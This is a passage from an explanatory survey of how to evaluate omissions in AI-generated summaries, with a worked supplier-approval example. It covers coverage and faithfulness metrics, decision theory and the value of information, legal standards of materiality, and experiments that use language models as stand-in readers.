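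When Santillana prompted five models for every fact the data could support, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%. This suggests that the models weren't leaving facts out simply because nobody had asked for them, but the result is odd enough that it needs to be replicated. Santillana also notes that failed calls to the scoring model can count as missing facts, which reversed one ranking until the outputs were scored again.

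The Formula 1 study did not involve document summaries or human judges. A second test on weather forecasts found the same effect, but weaker, probably because each forecast had few facts to leave out. Song and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they scored eight language models' summaries of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 was the most faithful and GPT-4 Turbo the most complete.

Support scores were designed to catch unsupported claims, not omissions. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) deliberately count a summary with an omission as factually consistent because they treat omission as a different kind of fault. The scores can do well at their intended task. On 2,246 news summaries, Song and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 to 0.84 between human faithfulness scores and those from SummaC, QAFactEval and G-Eval, but only 0.01 for BERTScore.

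Support checks can also improve the summaries themselves. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) trains a small entailment checker to judge unfinished sentences. As a language model writes a summary, the checker lowers the probability of any next word that would make the text unsupported. In one illustration, it steered the model away from giving a goalkeeper's first name as Jeremy and towards the correct name, Nicky. With this help, a model with 3 billion parameters matched the faithfulness of one with 8 billion while using half the memory. Correcting a name need not reduce coverage, but a filter that deleted every doubtful sentence could raise faithfulness while lowering coverage.

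Faithfulness checkers are limited even at detecting the errors they were designed to find. Tang and colleagues found that QAFactEval correctly classified 80% of news summaries from the oldest systems they tested but only 62% of those from the newest. Guessing would score 50%. The better version of SummaC fell from 79% to 70%. The newest systems in that study date from around 2020 and already made subtler mistakes than their predecessors.

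### Counting the facts that a summary covers

Deducting marks for everything a summary leaves out penalizes good and bad summaries alike, because every summary omits most of its source. *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports results for an embedding model trained to give high similarity only when a text keeps nearly all the facts of another. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the similarity between summary and source had a correlation of 0.21 with experts' consistency ratings before this training and 0.02 after it.

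A useful coverage score therefore needs a list of the facts that belong in the summary. The Pyramid method, introduced in 2004, takes its list from several reference summaries. As Huang and colleagues describe it, annotators divide the references into small units of meaning and weight each unit by the number of references that contain it. A summary's total is the sum of the weights of the units it includes. In the original method, the evaluator then divides this total by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

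Later protocols draw short facts, called *atomic content units*, from a reference summary and measure the share that the new summary conveys. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, automates this by using a model to split the reference into single claims and then checking whether the summary implies each one.

Song and colleagues' FineSurE uses a list of *keyfacts*, each a short sentence with one piece of key information. A person can write the list, or a language model can extract it. The evaluating model then goes through the list and decides whether the summary conveys each keyfact. The score is

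completeness = (keyfacts that the summary conveys) ÷ (all keyfacts on the list).

FineSurE reports three scores for a summary. Completeness is the share of keyfacts the summary conveys, faithfulness is the share of its sentences without factual errors, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that relate to a keyfact. In the worked example, a three-sentence summary conveys three of four keyfacts but has only one sentence without an error, so its completeness is 75% and its faithfulness is 33%.

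Several 2026 papers report coverage and faithfulness separately. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses FineSurE and describes faithfulness as a dimension that its completeness score does not assess. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), on summaries of ongoing conversations, checks faithfulness fact by fact and scores two kinds of completeness separately. One score measures whether a summary includes the important content from the latest stretch of conversation, and the other measures whether it includes the earlier information a reader needs to understand that stretch.

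Separate scores would expose a summary that says almost nothing, but they would not solve the problem of the failed audit. Suppose three summaries of the supplier all give its price, delivery record and quality certificate, and differ only in their fourth fact. The references for a Pyramid score are general profiles of the company written by four employees. All four profiles mention the price and the delivery record, three mention the certificate, and three mention the twelve years of trading. Only one mentions the audit, and only one mentions the head-office move. No other fact appears in more than two profiles.

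| Fourth fact in the summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Pyramid score | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has traded for twelve years | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | Approve |
| Failed its latest safety audit | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.86 | Reject |
| Moved its head office in 2021 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.86 | Approve |

The first summary scores 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 points, the maximum for four facts here. The other two score 12 points each, or 0.86 of the maximum. Unweighted coverage is 0.4 for all three because each includes four of the ten facts. Combining coverage with faithfulness does not distinguish them either, because every summary in the table has the same coverage and faithfulness scores.

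The Pyramid weights make the problem worse in this example. The only summary that would lead the officer to reject the supplier scores lower than the one without the audit, and no higher than the one with the head-office move, because the weights are based on what four people included in a general profile. If four purchasing officers had written the references for this approval decision, all of them would probably have mentioned the audit, and the scores would be far more sensible.

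A carefully chosen list of keyfacts also separates relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but the score counts every listed fact equally. Suppose an experienced buyer lists the price, the delivery record, the certificate, the audit and the required insurance. The original summary conveys three of these five facts and scores 0.6. Replacing the years of trading with the audit raises the score to 0.8, while replacing them with the head-office move leaves it at 0.6. But replacing them with the insurance would also give 0.8, and the officer would still approve a supplier that had failed its safety audit.

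Song and colleagues think people are best placed to write such lists because they understand the priorities of fields such as medicine and sales. Their results support this. FineSurE's correlation with human completeness scores was 0.69 with human-written keyfacts and 0.57 with keyfacts extracted by GPT-4, although the human-written version had an advantage because the human scores were based on the same list. The model agreed with people on whether a summary contained a given keyfact about as well as people agreed with one another (0.65 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). Choosing the keyfacts therefore seems harder than checking whether a summary contains them.

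Huang and colleagues tried to grade omissions by severity. Their annotators mark where a key point is missing, and a fixed table assigns severity by the grammatical role of the missing words. A missing subject, number or whole sentence is critical, whereas a missing place name is only major. This makes the grading more consistent because annotators do not rate severity themselves. However, a missing sentence about a failed audit gets the same grade as one about an August closure if the annotator considers both key points.

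### The human labels behind the scores

Developers usually judge an automatic score by how well it agrees with human labels, so they can only test whether it catches the problems those labels record. *UniSumEval* (2024) has annotators check each summary sentence for factual errors and, in a separate task, match a list of human keyfacts to the summary. If a dataset has only the factual-error labels, developers can't use it to test whether a score detects omissions.

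Benchmarks have disagreed about whether an omission makes a summary inconsistent. Laban and colleagues included Huang and colleagues' annotated summaries in a benchmark for checkers, and labelled a summary inconsistent if it had any of five "accuracy" errors, including omission. Only 6.6% of those summaries counted as consistent. Tang and colleagues later reused the same collection but relabelled summaries as consistent if their only faults were omissions, additions or repetitions. A checker that passed a true but incomplete summary would be wrong on the first benchmark but right on the second. The change makes sense for a measure of faithfulness, but it removed one of the few tests that penalized checkers for passing summaries that left out a key point.

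Annotators also often disagree about what the source supports. In the collections that Tang and colleagues gathered, reported agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.81 on kappa scales. They also found 100 summaries with conflicting labels in two collections, and corrected the labels by hand.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) identify a more systematic problem. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but most benchmarks have only one human label per summary, and annotators may pass a summary that is mostly right. If one of a summary's three sentences is false, the summary scores 0 under the usual definition but 0.67 when its sentence scores are averaged.

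To test whether human labels follow a summary's lowest sentence score or its average, Zhang and colleagues had five language models score every sentence in four benchmarks. In two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. The clearest case was HaluEval, a benchmark of 20,000 summaries, where the human labels had a correlation of 0.47 with the largest model's average scores and 0.39 with its minimum scores.

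Errors by the models could produce a similar pattern, because one false alarm can bring the minimum down to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and found that the models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to be valid. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which each of the five models had flagged at least one unsupported sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. A reviewer examined 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, and the models may have missed other errors, but this is good evidence that some of the human labels are too lenient.

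This makes the high correlations reported for faithfulness scores harder to interpret. The simpler version of SummaC and FineSurE's faithfulness score both average over sentences. If annotators also average, some of the agreement comes from shared leniency rather than from detecting every error. The study did not examine omissions, but annotators who overlook a false sentence in a summary are unlikely to notice missing facts reliably unless they have a list to check.

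Some recent work tries to make the scores more dependable. *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) trains a model to predict, with less computation, the scores that an evaluator such as FineSurE would give. It then groups similar documents and corrects the predictions within each group to make them *calibrated*, which means that summaries with a predicted completeness of 0.85 should also receive an average score of 0.85 from the evaluator. The method also estimates the average score of other systems' summaries of the same document, so a user can see whether a particular summary is better or worse than usual.

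This could save a lot of computing, but Liu and colleagues treat the compute-heavy evaluator's score as correct. If FineSurE gives the audit and the insurance equal weight, a score perfectly calibrated to it will too. Calibrating a score to decisions would instead require data on the decisions readers make from each source and from its summary. A score of 0.9 could then mean that nine in ten readers would make the same decision from either text.

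## When does a missing fact change a decision?

A missing fact changes a decision when knowing it would shift the reader's beliefs enough to make a different action the best one. This depends on what the reader stands to gain or lose, what the reader already knows, and which other facts are missing.

### The point at which the decision switches

In decision theory, a decision problem consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each action in each state, and the decision-maker's beliefs about how likely each state is. The purchasing officer can approve or reject the supplier. The supplier is either sound or unsound, where "unsound" means its factory is unsafe enough for the contract to fail. Suppose that approving a sound supplier gains the buyer £10,000, approving an unsound one loses £40,000, and rejecting either gains nothing.

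If *p* is the chance that the supplier is unsound, the average payoff from approving is

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*.

This equals zero when *p* is 20%, so the officer should approve below 20% and reject above it.

Suppose that after reading the summary, the officer believes there is a 10% chance of unsoundness. Approving is then worth 5 on average, so the officer approves. Learning of the failed audit would raise that estimate to 40%. Approving would then lose 10 on average, so the officer should reject.

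The loss from an omission is the payoff that the reader gives up by acting on the summary, judged by the beliefs that the source supports:

loss = (average payoff of the best action, given the source) − (average payoff of the action chosen from the summary, given the source).

For the failed audit, the loss is 0 − (−10) = 10. It can't be negative, because no action beats the best one, and it is zero if the summary still leads to the best action. With only the summary, the officer expects approval to gain 5 on average and can't see the loss.

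These numbers are invented, and a real evaluator would rarely know them exactly, but errors in them affect the size of the loss more than whether the decision flips. The chance that the supplier is unsound rises from 10% to 40% if unsound suppliers fail audits six times as often as sound ones. If they failed only three times as often, it would rise to 25% and the loss would be 2.5. If they failed ten times as often, it would rise to 53% and the loss would be about 16. The officer should reject in all three cases, so an evaluator could be confident that the omission flips the decision without knowing much about how large the loss is.

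### Facts that matter only together

Now suppose the file contains two lesser warnings instead of a failed audit. The factory's safety manager resigned in March, and a visitor reported a blocked fire exit. Each warning is about twice as common among unsound suppliers as among sound ones.

Given only the summary, the odds of unsoundness are 1 to 9. Either warning alone doubles them to 2 to 9, or 18%, and the officer still approves. Together the warnings double the odds twice, making them 4 to 9, or just over 30%, and the officer should reject.

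| What the officer knows | Chance of unsoundness | Average payoff from approving | Best decision | Loss from approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 10% | +5 | Approve | 0 |
| Summary and failed audit | 40% | −10 | Reject | 10 |
| Summary and resignation | 18% | +1 | Approve | 0 |
| Summary and blocked exit | 18% | +1 | Approve | 0 |
| Summary, resignation and blocked exit | About 30% | About −5 | Reject | About 5 |

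The calculation assumes the two warnings are independent evidence. If the exit was blocked only because nobody had replaced the safety manager, the second warning would add less, and the two together might not reach 20%.

Restoring one fact at a time would reveal no consequential omission in this summary, even though the full file leads to a different decision. The definition therefore has to cover sets of facts as well as single facts. Omitting a set *F* is consequential when *D*(*S* + *F*) ≠ *D*(*S*). Six omitted facts form 63 possible sets, and restoring them one at a time tests only six. Testing every set would be impossible for a hospital record with hundreds of sentences. But if the full source changes the decision and no single fact does, the evaluator knows to look for a combination of facts or a cause other than omission.

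Ranking facts by importance can have the same problem. Lin and colleagues score each source sentence separately for salience, keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring sentences and report those the summary does not cover. A tool like this would miss both the resignation and the blocked exit if it scored them just below the cut-off.

Redundant facts cause the opposite error. Suppose the file contains both the failed audit and a letter from the inspectors ordering repairs because of it, and the summary omits both. Restoring either one changes the decision, so an evaluator who restores them one at a time will count two consequential omissions, even though adding one sentence is enough. If the summary included both, deleting either one alone would not change the decision, and an evaluator who tested facts by deletion might conclude that neither mattered.

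Omitted facts can also cancel each other out. For example, the factory might have failed its audit in March, made repairs and passed a second audit in June. The officer would approve after reading either the full file or a summary that mentions neither audit, but would reject if only the March failure were added to the summary. Under the formal definition, omitting the March failure is therefore consequential, even though restoring it changes the right decision to a wrong one. The *add-back test* avoids this mistake because it applies only when the summary and the source lead to different decisions. It restores an omitted fact and checks whether the decision returns to the one made from the source.

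### What the missing information is worth

The loss of 10 applies to a supplier that has failed its audit. A developer deciding whether summaries should always include audit results also has to consider the suppliers that passed. The relevant measure is the *value of information*, the average improvement in payoff from learning something before choosing. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a classic treatment.

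Suppose 100 suppliers have the same summary, and 10 of them are unsound. Approving a sound supplier gains 10, and approving an unsound one loses 40. Six of the 10 unsound suppliers and 9 of the 90 sound ones failed their audits. An officer who doesn't know the audit results approves all 100 and gains an average of 5 per supplier. An officer who knows them rejects the 15 that failed and approves the other 85, of which 4 are unsound. The total payoff is then 81 × 10 − 4 × 40 = 650, or 6.5 per supplier across all 100.

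Audit results are therefore worth an average of £1,500 per supplier, even though they change the decision for only 15 suppliers in 100. If reading the full file takes more than £1,500 of the officer's time, and the audit is the only useful thing in it, relying on the summary is reasonable despite the occasional bad approval.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes a similar distinction for people who decide with help from AI. One of its measures averages the value of a type of information over all cases, as in the £1,500 figure. Another is used to find individual cases in which a person could have used a particular piece of information better. A developer designing a summary template needs the average, while someone investigating one bad approval needs the individual case.

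Comparing such values across different kinds of decision is harder. If a decision-maker is neutral about risk, analysts usually measure the value in money. Otherwise, analysts may use the increase in expected utility or the most that the person should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the increase in expected utility for such comparisons when attitudes to risk matter. A benchmark that averaged the losses from purchasing and medical decisions would face this problem, and would also have to put money and health on one scale.

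A stricter standard requires the summary to be as good as the source for every possible decision. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) worked out the mathematics for statistical experiments, but the reasoning also applies to documents. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, whatever actions are available, a decision-maker can do at least as well with its results as with the other's. It is *sufficient* for the other if someone who doesn't know the true state of the world could reproduce the other's results from its own, perhaps by rolling dice.

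Blackwell showed that a sufficient experiment is always more informative. He proved the converse only for problems with two possible states, such as sound and unsound. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

If the summarising model adds no knowledge of its own about the supplier, anyone who has the source can produce the summary from it. The source is then sufficient for the summary, so an ideal reader never does worse with the source than with the summary. The summary is sufficient for the source only if it preserves all the evidence about the states that matter to any decision, which hardly any summary could do.

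A summary can omit most of a file and still support one particular decision as well as the whole file does. If a one-word summary, "Approve" or "Reject", always matched the decision that the file supports, the purchasing officer would need nothing more. But the accounts clerk would learn nothing from it about payment terms.

These results apply to a reader who makes the best use of every fact. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that in theory extra information never has negative value, because a decision-maker can always ignore it, but that real people may misread it or give it the wrong weight. A tired officer could easily miss the failed audit on page 40 of the file, and could make a better decision from a short summary that mentions it.

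### Why the same omission affects readers differently

An evaluator needs to know whose decision the summary serves. Spärck Jones called a summary's situation "tied" if the summarizer knows in advance who will use the summary, for what and when, and "floating" if not. An evaluator can list the reader's possible actions and their payoffs if the situation is tied, but has to guess them if it is floating. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) observes that readers rarely state their background or purpose when they ask for a summary, so many situations that could be tied are floating in practice.

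The stakes determine how much risk a reader should accept. In general, the decision switches at

*p\** = gain ÷ (gain + loss),

where the gain comes from approving a sound supplier and the loss from approving an unsound one. With a gain of 10, omitting the failed audit flips the decision only if the possible loss is between 15 and 90. A buyer of paper clips who would lose only 5 should approve even after learning of the failed audit. A buyer of aircraft parts who would lose 500 should reject on the basis of the summary alone.

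Whether a missing fact changes a decision also depends on what the reader already knows. An officer who has worked with the supplier for years might put the chance that the supplier is unsound at 3% after reading the summary. Learning of the failed audit would raise that to about 16%, still below the 20% at which the officer would change the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes the more general point that the value of AI advice to a person depends on what it adds to the information they already have.

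Readers also draw different inferences from an omission. The 10% figure assumes that the officer infers nothing when the summary doesn't mention an audit. An officer who believes that the summarising program always reports failed audits would reasonably conclude that the supplier had passed, and would lower the estimated chance that it is unsound to about 5%. That officer would approve with more confidence than someone who knows that the program never mentions audits, and would have less reason to open the file.

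QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that garbling information can only pull beliefs back toward where they started. This assumes that readers understand how the information was garbled. In the example, the audit results would divide the 100 suppliers into some with a 40% chance of being unsound and others with a chance of about 5%, and omitting the results puts them all back at 10%. But if a program drops bad news and the reader takes its absence as good news, the reader's belief can move away from both the starting point and the truth.

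The actions available to a reader can matter as much as who the reader is. Suppose the officer can also pay 5 for an inspection that reveals for certain whether the supplier is sound. The officer would then approve only a sound supplier, so inspecting has an average payoff of 10(1 − *p*) − 5. Approving without an inspection is now best when *p* is below 12.5%, inspecting is best between 12.5% and 50%, and rejecting is best above 50%.

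With this third option, the resignation alone is a consequential omission. The resignation raises the chance of unsoundness from 10% to 18%, so the officer should order an inspection instead of approving. The blocked exit has the same effect. An experiment that offered readers only "approve" and "reject" would not detect either consequential omission. Doctors often have a similar middle option, because they can order another test when they are unsure whether to treat.

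### Agreeing with the source and being right

A decision made from the source can still be wrong because the source contains errors, the reader misjudges it, or an unlikely outcome happens.

If the supplier's file recorded another company's failed audit by mistake, a summary that omitted the audit would give the officer a better result, but only by luck. That is no reason to trust the summarization program unless it omits false facts more often than true ones.

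Judging each decision by its outcome can also be misleading. Suppose ten suppliers' files each support a 40% chance of unsoundness, and four of the suppliers turn out to be unsound. An officer who approves all ten is right six times, while one who rejects all ten is right four times. But the first officer loses £40,000 on each of the four unsound suppliers and gains £10,000 on each of the six sound ones, for a net loss of £100,000, while the second loses nothing. An evaluator who counted correct predictions would still prefer the summary that led the first officer to approve all ten.

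An evaluator with good records of outcomes should add up payoffs over many cases. Such records often don't exist or take years to collect, and nobody learns how a rejected supplier would have performed. Agreement with the source is much easier to measure, and it is a reasonable substitute if the sources are usually reliable and the readers usually interpret them well.

A true fact can lead some readers to a worse decision. Suppose an officer distrusts any company that has recently moved its head office. Restoring the move to the summary would make this officer reject the supplier, so omitting it is consequential by definition. But the move is not evidence about safety. If the rest of the file supports a 10% chance that the supplier is unsound, the omission prevents a mistake with an average loss of 5. The omission therefore counts against the summary if we count flipped decisions, but not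 if we calculate losses.

To separate bad information from bad judgement, an evaluator can compare readers with an ideal decision-maker. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* calculates the highest average payoff that anyone could achieve with the available information. If the ideal payoff is 5 with the summary and 6.5 with the source, the summary has lost information worth 1.5. If real officers gain only 4 with the source, they lose the other 2.5 through how they use the information, and a better summary might reduce that loss too.

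### How law and accounting define a material omission

Long before language models existed, courts and accountants used the term *material* for a fact that matters enough to the reader's decision. Their rules for omissions govern what companies tell investors, but they address many of the same difficulties that arise when an AI system informs a purchasing officer.

The standard American definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and then arranged to acquire all its assets in exchange for National securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a document recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the document left out several facts about National's influence over TSC and the terms of the deal.

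An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this would encourage companies to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", so it required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, meaning that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone would have voted differently, partly because courts can't establish that with certainty.

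So a fact can be material without changing the decision. A reasonable officer would probably give some weight to a blocked fire exit that raised the risk from 10% to 18%, even while approving the supplier. An evaluator who counts only changed decisions will miss such facts, but can detect them by measuring how much readers' beliefs change. *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013), a law article, argues that some investors, but not necessarily all, must react to a fact for it to be material. By that standard, the failed audit is material even though the buyers of paper clips and aircraft parts would ignore it.

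Under the "total mix" standard, the importance of an omission also depends on what readers already know. Northway complained that the document didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court did not consider this fact so obviously important that it could rule without a trial, because the document did disclose National's 34% stake and its five nominees among TSC's ten directors. The Court wrote that omitting those facts as well would have been material as a matter of law. It also considered the omissions about National's influence both separately and together, whereas testing one fact at a time would miss any combined effect.

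The importance of another disputed omission could depend on how a reader calculated the value of the offer. TSC's shareholders were to receive warrants, or rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The document gave the warrants' market price of $5.25 but left out an investment bank's estimate that they were worth about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium offered for TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that the premium was 14% at the share prices on the day the terms were set. The Supreme Court left the question for trial because it required "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer.

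When a missing fact concerns an uncertain event, the probability of that event also matters. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied three times that it was discussing a merger, then accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court adopted the *TSC* standard and held that the importance of the talks depended on both the probability of a merger and its magnitude. The officer's calculation also combines probability and magnitude. At the switching point, a 20% chance of losing 40 exactly offsets an 80% chance of gaining 10.

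The companies in *Basic* wanted a simple rule that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, because any single fact used as a cut-off will include too much or too little. It also rejected the view that denying the talks made them material, since a statement can be incomplete without leaving out anything significant. The Court again declined to set a fixed threshold in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, where the maker of a cold remedy argued that reports of users losing their sense of smell did not matter to investors without statistically significant evidence that the product was the cause.

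A material omission can be lawful. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur, and for years it did not discuss an international rule that would limit shipping fuel to 0.5%. Its share price fell 41% when it announced that storage contracts had dropped, partly because the market for that oil had declined. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a *pure omission* under Rule 10b-5(b), but can sue over a *half-truth*, a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. The law firm Kramer Levin notes in *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* that the Court gave no guidance on when a half-truth is misleading.

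Giving the supplier's 97% on-time figure without saying that it covers only domestic orders would be a half-truth. Leaving out the failed audit is closer to a pure omission, at least if nothing else in the summary concerns safety. The distinction helps an evaluator decide how to search, because a half-truth leaves a sentence to check against the source. But it doesn't predict harm well, because the officer loses 10 by approving the supplier whether or not the missing audit makes another sentence misleading.

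The International Accounting Standards Board's *Definition of Material* (2018) revised the test for which information is material to a company's financial statements. The old definition covered omissions that "could" influence users' decisions, and critics objected that almost anything could influence somebody. Under the new one, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to ..." the decisions of the primary users, such as investors and lenders. The test that Giannouris and colleagues apply to AI-written texts, whether a fact could plausibly affect the recipient's decision, falls somewhere between the two.

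The Board also assumes a reader who has a reasonable knowledge of business and studies the information diligently. A company must consider facts in combination as well as individually. A fact can also be present but obscured, for example by vague wording or a mass of unimportant detail. A summary that mentions "open compliance matters" in the last of thirty bullet points might get partial credit for coverage, but under this definition it could be as bad as one that leaves the audit out.

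These tests give an evaluator an established standard for facts that deserve weight without being decisive, but they don't specify how cautious the reasonable reader is. One evaluator might imagine an officer who worries about every safety record, while another imagines one who cares mainly about price, and they could disagree about the same omission without noticing why. If the payoffs are written down, the evaluators can argue instead about whether choosing an unsound supplier should count as a loss of 40, and the buyer's own records of failed contracts could help settle that.

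## Can a language model stand in for the reader?

A language model can make one decision from a source and another from its summary at very little cost, so researchers often use it as a *model reader* in place of a doctor or an investor. In experiments, model readers have changed their decisions far more often when given a summary than when rereading the source. These experiments are less reliable for identifying which omissions matter to people, because people and models given the same material have often responded to different facts.

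### Choosing sentences that preserve a prediction

An early method used a model reader both to write the summary and to judge it. *Decision-Focused Summarization* (Hsu and Tan, 2021) argued that what belongs in a summary depends on the decision it is meant to support. For example, a patient's smoking history is relevant to the risk of pancreatic cancer, even though a search of the notes for "pancreas" would not find it, but a knee injury is mostly irrelevant.

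They tested the idea on restaurant reviews from Yelp, where the outcome is known. The task was to predict a restaurant's average rating after 50 reviews from the text of its first ten. Hsu and Tan first trained a model, *f*, to make this prediction from all ten reviews. Their method, DecSum, then picks sentences from the full text *X* to form a summary *S*, and tries to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

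- *Decision faithfulness*, log |*f*(*S*) − *f*(*X*)|, is low when the model predicts nearly the same rating from the summary as from the full text.
- *Decision representativeness* compares the ratings that the model predicts from each summary sentence alone with those it predicts from each sentence of the full text alone. The term is the logarithm of the distance between the two distributions, so it is low when the summary has a similar mix of praise and complaints.
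- *Textual non-redundancy* adds up the similarity between each summary sentence and its closest match in the summary, so it is low when the sentences cover different points.

The program builds the summary one sentence at a time, each time adding a sentence that keeps the total low.

DecSum's summaries preserved the model's predictions almost perfectly. The mean squared difference between predictions from the summary and from the full text was 0.0005 for DecSum and at least 0.34 for standard summarisers, which correspond to typical differences of about 0.02 and 0.6 stars. DecSum had a large advantage, though, because it chose sentences using the same model that scored the summaries.

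Hsu and Tan then tested the summaries on people. They chose 200 pairs of restaurants that had equal average ratings after ten reviews but differed by at least one star after 50. Online workers read a short summary of each restaurant's reviews and guessed which restaurant would end up with the higher rating. The workers were right 54.7% of the time with DecSum's summaries, slightly but significantly better than guessing, and between 48.8% and 50.7% of the time with three other kinds of summary. The model was right for 85.5% of the same pairs, whether it read DecSum's summaries or all the reviews.

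A summary that was almost as useful to the model as the full reviews was therefore only slightly useful to people. The summaries may have left out what people needed, or people may be bad at forecasting restaurant ratings. It is unclear which, because the workers never predicted ratings from the full reviews. Hsu and Tan dropped that condition after people in a pilot found the reviews overwhelming.

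### Weighting missing facts by a simulated diagnosis

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, used GPT-4 to estimate how much each missing fact would matter to a doctor. They studied summaries of a patient's symptoms and history, made from conversations between patients and doctors. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts a list of atomic facts from the conversation. Separately, it lists up to ten possible diagnoses.
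2. It compares the facts with the summary and marks the omitted ones. A fact counts as omitted even if only part of it is missing.
3. It rates how important each fact is to the list of diagnoses. Omitting a critical fact carries a penalty of 1, an important one 0.5 and any other fact 0.1.
4. It gathers the facts that support or refute each diagnosis and groups those that point to the same process in the body. A fact in a group *S* gets a uniqueness score of 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of facts in the group.

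Each omitted fact *f* counts for the larger of its importance penalty *i<sub>f</sub>* and its uniqueness scores *u<sub>f</sub>*, and the summary's total is

Σ<sub>omitted *f*</sub> max(*i<sub>f</sub>*, *u<sub>f</sub>*<sup>1</sup>, …, *u<sub>f</sub><sup>k</sup>*).

The uniqueness score gives redundant facts less weight. Pain and swelling in the same place both suggest inflammation, so each scores 1/2, because a doctor who reads about only one can still suspect it. If the only sign of a *Listeria* infection is that the patient ate iceberg lettuce, a summary that omits the lettuce loses a full point, even when the infection is unlikely.

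In one example, a 49-year-old woman complained of tiredness and dizziness. GPT-4's summary left out her low haemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three details weighted 0.1 each: a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers, and the fact that she was not short of breath. The omissions total 1.8 points. These weights depend on the list of diagnoses being right. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip to Vermont could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

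The weights did not affect how the summarising models ranked. The average penalty per omission was between about 0.62 and 0.66 for all eight models tested, so a plain count of omitted facts puts them in the same order. The weights are probably more useful for deciding which omissions in a single summary to look at first.

Three doctors checked GPT-4's answers for 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with it in 80.0% of cases on whether a fact was missing, and in 89.3% on how important the fact was. However, the doctors saw precomputed answers to most of the questions and changed only those they disagreed with, which probably raised the agreement. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which answers were precomputed, and in one account they included the importance ratings. On 51 other facts, the doctors' own importance ratings matched exactly in only 78% of cases, although three people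 are less likely to all agree than two.

Even full agreement would not show that the omissions change diagnoses, because GPT-4 only predicts how much the list of diagnoses would change without a given fact. Nobody removes the fact and runs the diagnosis again, or makes a diagnosis from the summary, to produce the score.

### Counting flips in financial summaries

Lee and colleagues compared decisions made from the source with decisions made from the summary. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. A language model condensed each document into 20 bullet points.

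Two smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as readers. From either text, they estimated the probability that the company's shares would lose more than 5% in the next quarter (bearish), gain more than 5% (bullish) or do neither (neutral). Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision. For *N* documents,

flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> **1**[*D*(summary<sub>*i*</sub>) ≠ *D*(source<sub>*i*</sub>)],

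where **1**[…] is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they don't.

They also measured how far the probabilities moved, using the *total variation distance*:

TVD = ½ Σ<sub>*v*</sub> |*p*<sub>summary</sub>(*v*) − *p*<sub>source</sub>(*v*)|,

where *v* runs over bearish, neutral and bullish.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose a reader of the source gives probabilities of 10% bearish, 30% neutral and 60% bullish, and a reader of the summary gives 20%, 35% and 45%. The distance is 0.15, but both readers are bullish, so there is no flip. If the probabilities instead go from 30%, 36% and 34% to 30%, 34% and 36%, the distance is only 0.02, but the decision flips from neutral to bullish. A high flip rate could therefore come from many trivial shifts in close cases, which is a good reason to report both.

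Summaries of the filings, written by GPT-5.4-mini in a single pass, flipped 31.5% of decisions, compared with a noise floor of 7.0%. For earnings calls, the rates were 24.9% and 5.7%. The average distance also rose, from 0.050 to 0.153 for filings, so close cases don't explain the whole effect. Three other summarising models also produced flip rates more than twice the noise floor.

The decision depended partly on which model wrote the summary. On average, summaries of the same document by two different models led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. In a check on 150 documents, with summaries of 5 to 40 bullet points, longer summaries brought the probabilities closer to those from the source, but the flip rate stayed well above the noise floor.

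### What the add-back test shows

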